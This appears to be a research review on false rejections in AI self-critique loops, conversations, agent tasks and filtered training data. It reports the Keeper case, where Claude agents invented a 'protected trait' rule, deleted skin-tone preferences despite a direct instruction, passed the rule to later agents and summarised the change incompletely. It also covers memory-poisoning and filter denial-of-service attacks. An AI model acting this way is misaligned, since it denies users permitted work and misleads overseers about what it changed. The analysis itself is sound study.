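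Recovery can also slow down once the easy cases have been corrected. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and gained little afterwards. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round, it would have corrected about half of the original errors by the third. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving, to 68% and 61%.

Such differences greatly affect the long-run share of rejected items. As an invented example, suppose a is 5% for every item, while b is 80% for three-quarters of the items and zero for the rest. The average recovery rate after the first check is 60%, and applying it to every item gives a long-run rejected share of 7.7%. But the quarter that can't recover all end up rejected, and adding the rejected items from the other three-quarters brings the true share to about 29%.

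Uneven rates can also limit false rejections. Suppose instead that rejected items never recover, but only a tenth of the items are at risk, each with a 50% chance of rejection per round. The average risk at the first check is again 5%. The share rejected can never exceed 10%, because the checker always accepts the rest, whereas every item would eventually be rejected if each had a 5% risk in every round.

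Reitich tested how well average rates predict the final accuracy of a two-step chain. One model revised its answers after reading another model's solution, then a third model checked and repaired the results. Predictions from the average rates were off by 12 percentage points on one kind of problem. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut that error to under 2 points.

The rates also changed with the information the model received. A model revising 357 working programs broke 28 of them on its own and 100 when given a second model's notes. A system that attaches a checker's objections to a benign answer before asking for a rewrite changes the information in a similar way, so its values of a and b have to be measured with those objections included.

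## What happens when a model criticises and rewrites its own answers

In a self-critique loop, the model rewrites its answer after each round of criticism. Unlike a filter that blocks whole answers, a rewrite can remove one bad sentence and keep the rest, but it can also remove good sentences.

### An answer that shrinks

Suppose someone asks a model how much paracetamol an adult can safely take. The model's first draft contains four facts: the usual dose is 500 mg to 1 g, doses should be at least four hours apart, the limit is 4 g in 24 hours, and many cold remedies contain paracetamol that counts towards the limit.

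The model then receives a standing prompt to identify ways in which its answer is harmful. It objects that a reader could learn from the limit how much would be an overdose, and its rewrite replaces the figure with advice to follow the packet. When it receives the same prompt again, it objects that it has given doses without knowing the reader's weight or liver health. The second rewrite drops the dose and the interval and recommends asking a pharmacist, keeping only the warning about cold remedies of the original advice.

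The model never refused, so a test that searches for refusal phrases would count the final answer as a success. But the final answer has lost three of its four facts, including the one most useful for avoiding an accidental overdose. This is a softer form of rejection, called dilution here, in which rewriting removes benign content from an answer that the user still receives. A tester can measure dilution by listing the permitted, relevant facts in the first draft and calculating the percentage missing from the final answer, which is 75% in this case.

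Recovery looks unlikely in such a loop because the prompt mentions only harm and doesn't tell the model to check for the missing dose limit. The recovery rate in the two-state model may therefore be close to zero, which would produce amplification if real loops behave this way.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

The best-known loop of this kind is the first stage of Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it as advice against hacking. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using one of 16 principles picked at random.

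Bai and colleagues scored the results with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell. A model that scores only helpfulness will give a higher score to the answer that names the hacking app, so the fall is not clear evidence of dilution. All the prompts were attempts to elicit harm, so the experiment doesn't estimate the rejection rate or the recovery rate for benign answers.

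The researchers read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. The revised answers were rarely evasive, but the largest model's critiques often contained "inaccurate or overstated criticisms". An overstated critique does little damage when the answer gives instructions for hacking wifi, but it could lead the model to remove the dose limit from the paracetamol answer.

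Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested a milder intervention in which they told models to avoid bias and, in one condition, had them reason about how to do so before answering. In one experiment, the model decided whether to admit a student to a law class, and only the student's race varied. A 175-billion-parameter model discriminated against Black students by 3% without the instruction and in their favour by 7% with the instruction and the reasoning.

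The same intervention cut the model's score on a test of stereotyping by 84%. But the test's questions gave too little information to answer, so "can't be determined" was always correct, and a model that had only become less likely to give a definite answer would also have improved. The study shows that a model can overcorrect when told to avoid a fault, but it did not measure refusals or follow answers through successive rewrites.

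*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used repeated rounds of self-review. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again using the review. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
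|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but these rates measure correctness, not safety. GPT-3.5's accuracy probably fell so sharply on CommonSenseQA because the test's wrong options are plausible enough that a prompt to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

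The wording of the review prompt affected how far scores fell, but the effect differed between benchmarks. A prompt to report any serious problems lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score by 18.5 points in the first round, while a prompt to verify the answer and explain lowered it by 4. On CommonSenseQA, the verification prompt lowered the score more, by 40 points compared with 26.5. So the results don't support a simple rule that models invent more faults when asked to look for them.

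In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found evidence of leniency instead. They ran six models through up to ten rounds of feedback and rewriting and measured self-bias, the model's score for its own output minus the true score. On Yoruba-to-English translations, marked on a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, based on one graduate student's ratings. The translations hadn't measurably improved. In one example, GPT-4 and the human both marked the first attempt at −11. After two rewrites, the human's mark was still −11, but GPT-4's was a perfect 0.

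Part of this growth may come from the loop's acceptance rule. The system kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which favours drafts that the model overrates. A safety loop with the same rule might become more lenient over time, rejecting fewer benign answers but passing more harmful ones. The scores here measure quality, so they can't be used to estimate how often a safety loop would make either error.

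The study incidentally recorded some false refusals. In both the first and fifth rounds, Gemini declined to give feedback on seven of 100 translations because it considered their topics sensitive. If these were the same seven each time, the refusals had neither spread to other translations nor been reversed. Seven cases are far too few to establish a rate.

### What newer models changed

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), a reply to Huang and colleagues, argues that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. Those conditions can't be sufficient, because accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 under both.

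*MatSciBench* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that models find faults in their own work that aren't there. Across five models that do not reason at length before answering, self-correction made 342 answers to materials-science questions worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a nonexistent problem. Self-correction did the most harm where first answers were usually right, as Reitich's break-even calculation would predict.

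More recent models do better, though unevenly. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether 13 models could tell when an error in a simulation undermines the recommendation based on it, and then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra had initially abandoned many valid recommendations, and its review helped mainly by restoring them. A safety loop would similarly need to restore legitimate answers it had wrongly rejected, but *SIRIS* measured technical judgement rather than safety decisions.

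A vague challenge can make a strong model give up a correct answer. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of 20 correct answers, while several other models abandoned none. Critiques of the structure of the reasoning did less damage. The paper argues that stronger models are more vulnerable to the vague challenge, but it sampled only 20 correct answers per model.

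Models can also recover from mistakes planted in their reasoning. In one example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted "3+4=6" into a model's working. The reasoning then reached a wrong total of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found similar recoveries in models not specially trained to reason. A follow-up experiment could plant a false accusation of harm and count how often the model keeps its benign answer.

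Reasoning models also do some self-criticism before the first draft. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that a model can decide to refuse at any point in its chain of thought. For some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes, so a small chance difference in wording may determine whether the user gets an answer.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model reconsiders its first impression. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that most current reasoning models stay cautious throughout their reasoning, and argues that this contributes to over-refusal. Its evidence comes from 1,000 harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how many benign answers are lost. When *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to prompts that only looked harmful, false refusals changed little and in no consistent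 direction.

### False refusals with and without a self-check

Researchers keep building these loops because they can be very effective against attacks. In *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), a model that handles images and text reviewed its answers against a written policy, and the share of safe answers under one attack rose from below 40% to over 90%. That test used only harmful requests, so it did not measure either rate for benign answers.

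*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how safeguards affect benign requests. It compares several of them on FalseReject, the collection of benign requests worded to look harmful. Self-Reminder prompts the model to watch for harmful intent, and Self-Exam has it re-evaluate its own output. The paper's own method has the model score each request for danger before answering. While the model writes, a gate modelled on a single neuron controls when a small safety-trained model steers the text, and the danger score sets how strongly. The table gives the percentage of benign requests that each model handled acceptably.

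| Model | No safeguard | Self-Reminder | Self-Exam | Shen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79.2 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 45.1 |

Acceptance of benign requests fell on all three models, although Shen and colleagues write that their method reduces unsafe answers without increasing false rejection. One likely cause is that the scoring prompt has the model disregard claimed intent, fictional framing and educational purpose, which are often the details that make an alarming request harmless.

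Self-Exam is closest to the self-critique loop because it checks the model's output. Qwen3 lost 8.9 of its 60 percentage points, or about 15% of its previously acceptable answers. Vicuna lost 11% and Llama lost 29%. If the check can only block answers, these figures estimate how often one round rejects acceptable answers. The experiment had no second round, so it could not measure recovery.

Results on XSTest were less clear. Self-Exam raised the error rate on every model, by 1.5 points on Qwen3 and 4.7 on Vicuna. But Shen and colleagues' figure combines mistakes on safe and unsafe questions, so it shows neither the rejection rate nor the recovery rate.

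Other ways of strengthening self-reflection have similar side effects. *Self-Guard* (2026) amplified the internal signals associated with safety awareness, and refusal words became more likely on every model size and benchmark tested. This result measures a tendency to refuse, not either rate. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared safety-training methods on 500 ordinary requests. Models trained with one method, R2D, refused many harmful requests but also refused benign ones substantially more often. The comparison estimates how often models refuse ordinary requests under each method, but not how often they recover from those refusals.

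*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) reports the closest thing to a long series of checks on benign answers. The method pauses every 32 tokens, shows the model the text so far and compares the probabilities it assigns to "harmless" and "harmful". If "harmful" is more likely, the model returns to the last point it judged safe and tries again. Phan and colleagues allowed one, two, four or eight checks, or as many as the answer's length required.

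With unlimited checks, the success rate of one set of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.5% to 5.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.8% without checks, 81.7% with eight and 80.7% with unlimited checks. Accuracy should have dropped if the checks had often rejected arithmetic and the model had failed to recover. The checks seem to reject plainly harmless text rarely, or the model seems to recover well when they do, but final accuracy doesn't show which.

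Arithmetic questions rarely sound dangerous, so they are unlikely to trigger a safety filter. Scores also held steady at about 28% on GPQA, whose chemistry questions often triggered Anthropic's early classifiers. But GPQA has four options per question, so 28% is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and losing a few per cent of answers would hardly change the score. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their simple choice between two words may misclassify benign text.

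### Discarding a draft and starting again

A model can also abandon a draft and start again. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained two models to produce a reset marker when their text turned unsafe. The system then hides the text before the marker from the user, and the model starts a new answer while keeping that text in its context. The backtracking version of Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 safety-test prompts, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without backtracking.

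It reset on 49.9% of those prompts, and the smaller Gemma model reset on 60.6%. These rates are roughly six to ten times the share of unsafe answers from the models without backtracking, which suggests that many resets were unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because a model that can start again may begin more bad answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge false positives. In one case, a model declined to write a fake-news tutorial, then reset and declined again in different words.

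The training data may have encouraged this. Zhang and colleagues included examples that penalised resetting from a safe draft to an unsafe answer, but none that penalised resetting from one safe answer to another. Training therefore did little to discourage unnecessary resets when both answers were safe.

On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset. On safety prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second. A false reset does no harm beyond this delay if the new answer is as good as the old one. But if the discarded draft makes the model more cautious, it could replace a good answer with a refusal. Zhang and colleagues didn't test benign requests that sound dangerous, which are the cases that matter most, so their experiment doesn't show how often false resets happen on such requests or how often they turn good answers into refusals.

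Later methods discard less. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) replaces only the offending passage, on the grounds that restarting several pages because of one toxic phrase is wasteful. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model identify the type of violation and how far to go back, and lets operators adjust the probability of backtracking for each type. In the paracetamol example, a partial rewrite could preserve the advice about cold remedies, but it could still remove the dose limit by mistake. Neither paper's design addresses whether, or how often, a wrongly removed passage returns.

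No published study appears to have followed sensitive but benign answers through many rounds of safety critique and rewriting. Self-Exam gives a rough rejection rate for one round, but the recovery rate for such answers is unknown.

### Evidence, limits and fresh reviewers

One proposed remedy is to give the critic evidence from outside the model. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% instead of falling sharply. The model couldn't spoil a right answer because the loop stopped as soon as it gave one, but a system that already has the correct answer doesn't need the model. Xu and colleagues used feedback from a separate model that could see a human translation. GPT-4 received only the location, type and severity of each error, and in their example, the score a human gave its translation rose from −11 to −1 after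 two rewrites.

More realistic feedback can also help. In *ToolRM* (2025), a model was 11.4 points more accurate at correcting its own tool calls with a trained critic than with no critic. An untrained critic produced all but 2 points of that gain, so having a critic mattered more than training it. However, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models made poor use of outside feedback on moral questions.

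*Enmo Safety* (2026) used outside tests to control a loop that revises a model's instructions instead of its answers. Over seven rounds, another model proposed changes to the system prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the loop rejected those that made the test results worse. One accepted change cut refusals of benign requests from 33.3% to 26.7% without increasing unsafe behaviour. The loop also rejected two changes that would have made the model less safe. It could reduce false refusals because, unlike a prompt that asks only about harm, it measured them. If a search found the 4 g limit in official guidance, the critic would have a good reason to keep the paracetamol answer, but these studies didn't test that.

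Limiting the number of rounds is simpler. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance settles over successive rounds, and Phan and colleagues found little extra protection beyond eight checks. A limit therefore need not reduce safety much. It can't prevent damage in the first round, though, when GPT-3.5 lost 38 points on CommonSenseQA. A limit of one round would have prevented a further 7-point drop for Llama 2 on GSM8K.

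A third approach is to use a reviewer that can't see the earlier criticism. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) gives its critic only the question and the proposed answer, and tells it not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. The critic may flag an error only if it can name a specific mistake, and it may report that it found no errors. Unlike a prompt that asks how an answer is harmful, these instructions don't presume that the answer is at fault.

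Hiding earlier rounds from the model may not be enough to prevent self-bias, which still grew in Xu and colleagues' loop even though the models saw only the latest draft or feedback. A direct test would be to give reviewers the same benign drafts, with and without the earlier critique, and compare how many lost facts they restore.

Such a test would also need harmful requests, because a new round of feedback can reverse a correct refusal. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a small Qwen model refused to write a Twitter bio for a white nationalist, then wrote one after receiving feedback on its answer.

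## Rejections that persist in conversations and agent tasks

A self-critique loop usually ends after a few rounds, but a conversation can last for hours and an agent may work on one project for weeks. A language model carries only text from one reply to the next. Before each reply it rereads the conversation, including its own messages, and an agent also reads the notes, code and stored facts from previous steps. A rejection that stays in this text, called the model's context, can affect later steps.

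Suppose a developer gets a crash fixed, then pastes in a small program that triggers the crash and receives a refusal. Even a request to rename a variable could then fail, for several reasons.

A filter that scores the whole conversation will score the pasted program again with each new request, and the program can push the total over the threshold whatever the request is. The block is likely to repeat because checkers usually give the same result for unchanged text. The line in Drupal's default prompt stopped translation in this way.

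Even without a filter, a model may repeat its own refusal. It generates text that fits the conversation so far, so it is more likely to refuse again if it has just declined security work. The developer may be able to reverse this by explaining what the program is for.

An agent can also write its caution down, perhaps in a code comment forbidding tests that crash the server. A later session without the refusal in its context will probably treat the comment as a project requirement.

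A tester could distinguish these causes by editing the conversation. If the blocks continue after the tester deletes the refusal but keeps the program, the program is the likely trigger. If they continue after the tester deletes the program but keeps the refusal, the model is probably imitating its earlier refusal. A rule saved in a file would still apply after either edit and in a new conversation.

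All of these would reduce the recovery rate. Experiments on imitation give mixed results.

### Benign requests after a refusal

Jordan's main experiment comes closest to a direct test. It used 60 questions that each asked for an opinion on which institution of some kind deserved a particular criticism. Each of nine models received every question ten times in each of several conditions. In one condition, the question opened the conversation. In another, it came after the model had answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. In a third, it came after a larger version, which the models nearly always declined, that told them to rank every institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The table shows how often two judges agreed that the model had answered the original opinion question.

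| Model | Asked directly | After an answered question | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
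| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering after it declined the larger request, and an innocuous factual question had just as strong an effect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, the drop seems to come from having any earlier exchange in the conversation rather than from a persistent refusal. All nine models were more likely to answer after the larger request than after a question they had answered. One guess is that a factual question sets a factual tone, which makes a bare opinion seem out of place.

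The larger request complicates the comparison because the user then asks for less, and models may be more likely to answer after that concession. Jordan therefore also asked the questions after a refusal on an unrelated topic. Five models then answered about 12 to 30 percentage points less often than when asked directly, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered 16.8 and 10.7 points more often. So an unrelated refusal does seem to make several models less likely to answer, though some of the drop could come from the change of subject. Jordan acknowledges that the experiment lacked the condition needed to check this, in which the model first answers an unrelated question.

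Jordan chose the 60 questions partly because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, so the percentages don't measure how often models refuse in general. Opinions about institutions are also very different from code. When Jordan ran the same sequence on requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions, Opus 5 lost 13.3 points instead of gaining 36.5.

Changing what the request asked for worked much better. Jordan rewrote 265 such requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. These were new conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the models would recover after a refusal. The developer who needs a working program would also get only an explanation of how the crash happens.

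Stronger evidence that refusals persist comes from studies of attacks. Jordan cites a multilingual study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. The drop may partly reflect the requests themselves, since a model is more likely to refuse a blatant request both at the start and later. But Wei and colleagues (2023), whom Jordan also cites, inserted invented examples of refusals into the context, and this reduced attack success. Neither result measures the effect on harmless requests.

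Fewer studies have examined longer benign conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) ran four models through 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each and checked the responses by hand. Each model saw the current prompt and up to four of its own previous responses. As the conversations went on, full compliance fell from 70% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1, and from just under 40% to 27% for Qwen2-VL.

The paper attributes the decline to the models losing track of the conversation. Accumulated refusals can't explain it directly, because the models never had more than four earlier responses in context. Refusals could still persist if each one made another more likely while it remained in context. Testing that would require comparing the turns that followed a refusal with those that followed an answer.

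*Useless but Safe?* (2026) measures recovery more directly, using checklists to assess whether a model becomes helpful again once the user clarifies a benign intent. It notes that earlier over-refusal studies usually report overall refusal rates and ignore how refusals develop during a conversation. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism and tracks refusals and ordinary answers through a long interaction.

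Users may give up before a model recovers. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which studied emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that repeating a refusal word for word leads to an "interactional dead end", where the user either escalates or leaves. The paper recommends following a refusal with an attempt at repair, such as acknowledging the user's point of view or suggesting a next step. Persistent refusals can also look rarer in logs than they are, because users who leave add no further turns.

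### A rule spreads at Keeper

Agents can turn caution into a rule that persists after the conversation ends. In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of doing this to his product. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the fullest version of his account. What follows is the company's version of events, based on a timeline and four redacted exhibits that Kozloski released.

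Keeper's attraction model uses the looks members ask for in a partner. On 15 October an engineer told Claude to test all of these preferences, including skin tone. Five days later Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep all of them unless they hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. About an hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and excluded it by default. Half an hour after that, another helper extended the rule to skin tone.

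On 22 October Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. A few hours later, a review agent advised letting a human decide. The agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". On 20 November a different agent on a new task adopted the rule that skin tone was protected.

According to Keeper, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Nearly a quarter of these losses included other traits, because the code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. For example, if a member wanted light skin and blue eyes, the code also discarded the preference for blue eyes. The rule also removed preferences about features the model didn't track, such as freckles.

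If the account is accurate, the damage grew because agents widened the rule from ethnicity to skin tone and then to anything in the same sentence. The two-state model describes this widening poorly because it assumes a fixed chance of rejection at each round. It does describe what happened once the rule was in the code, when every matching preference failed and none could recover until someone removed the rule.

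Keeper had told Claude to keep the preferences, so deleting them was an error under Keeper's instructions. The agents' hesitation is easier to understand. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that other users were uneasy about Kozloski's project, which one called "a race and iq based dating app". The review agent's advice to ask a person seems reasonable given such doubts.

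Kozloski and his critics disagree about how secretive Claude was. Kozloski wrote that it had added the rules "silently". Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disagreed because Claude had told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and this was also in one line of the summary sent with the code. Other critics pointed to a message where Claude proposed excluding something "unless you say yes". Kozloski replied that this message was about a different question, and that Claude had known some preferences were missing when it drafted a message saying they were all included.

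Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* adds that Claude noted internally on 22 October that the restriction would stay unless the team lead approved a change. If so, Claude was waiting for the lead's permission to keep the preferences, even though the lead had already asked to keep them by default.

### Sabotage or overcaution

Keeper's complaint was one of several that week. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once did contract work for Anthropic, wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude had treated a non-binding draft consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60% of his test players. He counted 58 such policies in his game, though in his own audit he attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents.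 Another developer reported Claude had written fixed limits into his software, which later Claude sessions treated as unavoidable.

Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied on 27 November that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He wrote that some of the reports looked like what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to Mint, he also said that several models, including Opus 5.5, had shown similar behaviour.

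Users had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had hidden some limits on AI research in Fable 5 until the backlash that Goldman reported in June. Anthropic also says that in training Fable 5.2 it limited certain research skills, such as writing low-level code for AI chips. Arbus told Schirano that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is serving users. So a user could get weaker help on those subjects without anyone sabotaging their particular project.

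The Keeper exhibits fit overcaution better than a concealed plan. The code openly named skin tone as a protected field, and Claude mentioned the deletion to the engineer at least once. But "overcaution" mainly describes the behaviour and doesn't explain why an agent would keep a rule that contradicts a direct instruction. It is also unclear how often this happens.

Some of the other evidence is very weak. One user pressed Claude about Keeper until it wrote "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", while adding that it couldn't confirm or rule out a motive. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that a model will almost always apologise when an angry user confronts it, even if its choice was good. The apology proves little, though asking a model why it did something can still turn up a forgotten instruction from hundreds of lines earlier.

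Audits by rival models have a similar problem. Kozloski said he told Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. Another developer asked Neon to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Prompts like these presume a fault, as does a prompt to list the ways an answer is harmful. Keeper's code and its test of a deleted preference are better evidence, because a person can check them without relying on Neon's assessment.

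Breunig also doubts that safety training is always the cause. When he ran experiments with Claude, an offhand remark could lead it to change several variables in the next run without telling him. He saw similar problems with GPT and GLM, and says models with their guardrails removed also make such changes. He attributes this to developers training models to act without constantly asking questions, which leads the models to fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions. But Keeper's agents had an explicit instruction, so a gap can't fully explain what they did.

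### When remembering looks like an attack

Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. Attackers can plant false information in it, such as their own address in place of a colleague's, and wait for the agent to use it. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that looks for these attacks in an agent's tool-call log. It flags a session if the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message.

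An attack that relies on a planted address has to follow this sequence if the agent can get the address only by looking it up. An honest assistant follows the same sequence when it looks up a client's address before emailing a report. Across 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of benign sessions. It flagged every benign session that contained the sequence, so the range mostly reflects how often each model looked something up before sending.

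If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the flags would be correct, so there would be at least 25 false alarms for every real attack. Leong also tried checking the recipient, but this flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and requiring both warning signs still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first-stage filter, but Leong has since withdrawn that advice.

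The false positives would recur even with no old refusal in the context. An assistant whose job is to email clients will look up addresses and trigger the detector every day. Clearing the conversation wouldn't help, because the task itself produces the pattern the detector flags. The detector has no information about what the agent retrieved or whether it was trustworthy.

An attacker may also cause false alarms deliberately. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that planted text can make a safety filter reject a user's later, legitimate requests. This is a denial-of-service attack, which aims to make a system unusable rather than to extract harmful output. To the victim, the filter looks overcautious, so a sudden run of blocks on routine work is a reason to check saved prompts and stored text for changes, as well as to adjust the threshold.

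### Clearing, asking and reviewing

Starting a new conversation is the simplest remedy and the only one with experimental evidence. When *Beyond Over-Refusal* removed the earlier responses from the context, three of its four models refused about as often as before or slightly less. The fourth refused much more often, probably because the technical conversation had made the requests look harmless. Jordan's results also vary by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of the questions in a fresh conversation and 1.7% after declining the larger version, while Opus 5 would answer less than half as many questions after starting again. Deleting only the passage that triggered a filter, as the Drupal user did, keeps the useful context, but the user has to know which passage it was.

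Starting a fresh conversation also leaves saved rules in place. Arbus suggested asking Claude to review and remove the rules it had made for itself. This is easy to try, but there appears to be no published test of it. A model won't remove a rule if it overlooks it or believes a person wrote it. It would be safer to search the code and notes as well, and to record who asked for each restriction. Breunig tried prevention, using standing instructions that told the model to freeze its variables and change one thing at a time. He says this "largely fixed" the silent edits, but this is one user's experience with a different kind of error.

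Human review of repeated blocks is also untested in these settings. With a detector like Leong's, it would be labor-intensive, since a reviewer would open at least 25 harmless sessions for each attack found. Review makes more sense for a small number of consequential changes, such as deleting what customers have asked for, provided the agent must wait for an answer before continuing. Keeper's review agent could only give advice. The company shipped about a million lines of code a week, and Kozloski said no person had read every line.

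## When filtered output becomes training data

Keeper could restore its members' preferences by removing a rule from its code, but a checker's mistakes are much harder to remove once a model has learned from them. Developers often have a model write examples, use a checker to discard or mark down the bad ones, and train the next version on the results. If the checker wrongly discards some benign answers, the next version sees fewer of them and will probably write fewer. This loop is slower than one within a rewrite or a conversation because each round requires training, but its effects carry over into every new conversation.

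### The arithmetic of repeated selection

Suppose a model writes several kinds of text, and kind i makes up a share s_i of its output. The checker keeps texts of that kind with probability k_i, and the next model reproduces the mix it learned from. The new share is:

s_i′ = s_i k_i / (s_1 k_1 + s_2 k_2 + …)

The denominator is the proportion of all text that the checker keeps. Only the relative sizes of the k values matter, so a checker that discards half the text at random leaves the mix unchanged.

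Suppose a benign topic, such as fertiliser chemistry, makes up 10% of a model's output, and the checker keeps texts on this topic 90% as often as other texts. The ratio of fertiliser texts to other texts starts at 1 to 9, and each round of filtering and training multiplies it by 0.9. After ten rounds the ratio is about 0.039, so fertiliser texts make up about 3.7% of the output.

Developers can slow this decline by adding some of the original data back in each round. If a fifth of the training data always has the original mix, the share changes according to:

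s′ = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.9s / (1 − 0.1s)

| Rounds | Topic's share, filtered output only | Topic's share, with a fifth original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 7.3% |

With the original data included, the share settles near 7.3%. However badly the checker performs, the share cannot fall below 2%, because the original data makes up a fifth of the training data and supplies that much by itself.

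The checker's false-positive rate on the topic is the same in round ten as in round one. If it rejects nothing else, the share of all output it rejects falls from 1% at first to less than 0.4% after ten rounds, because the model has almost stopped writing the texts that trigger it. An operator who monitored only the rejection rate would think the filter was improving. If the loop amplifies the filter's errors, the effect is mostly text that the model no longer writes, so a tester has to look for missing answers as well as rejected ones.

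The same formula applies to the different replies a model might give to one question. Suppose the model answers a benign chemistry question nine times out of ten and declines once. The checker rejects a tenth of the full answers and accepts every refusal. After ten rounds, the model declines 24% of the time. If it had never declined, the formula would keep refusals at zero, because selection only changes the proportions of replies the model already gives.

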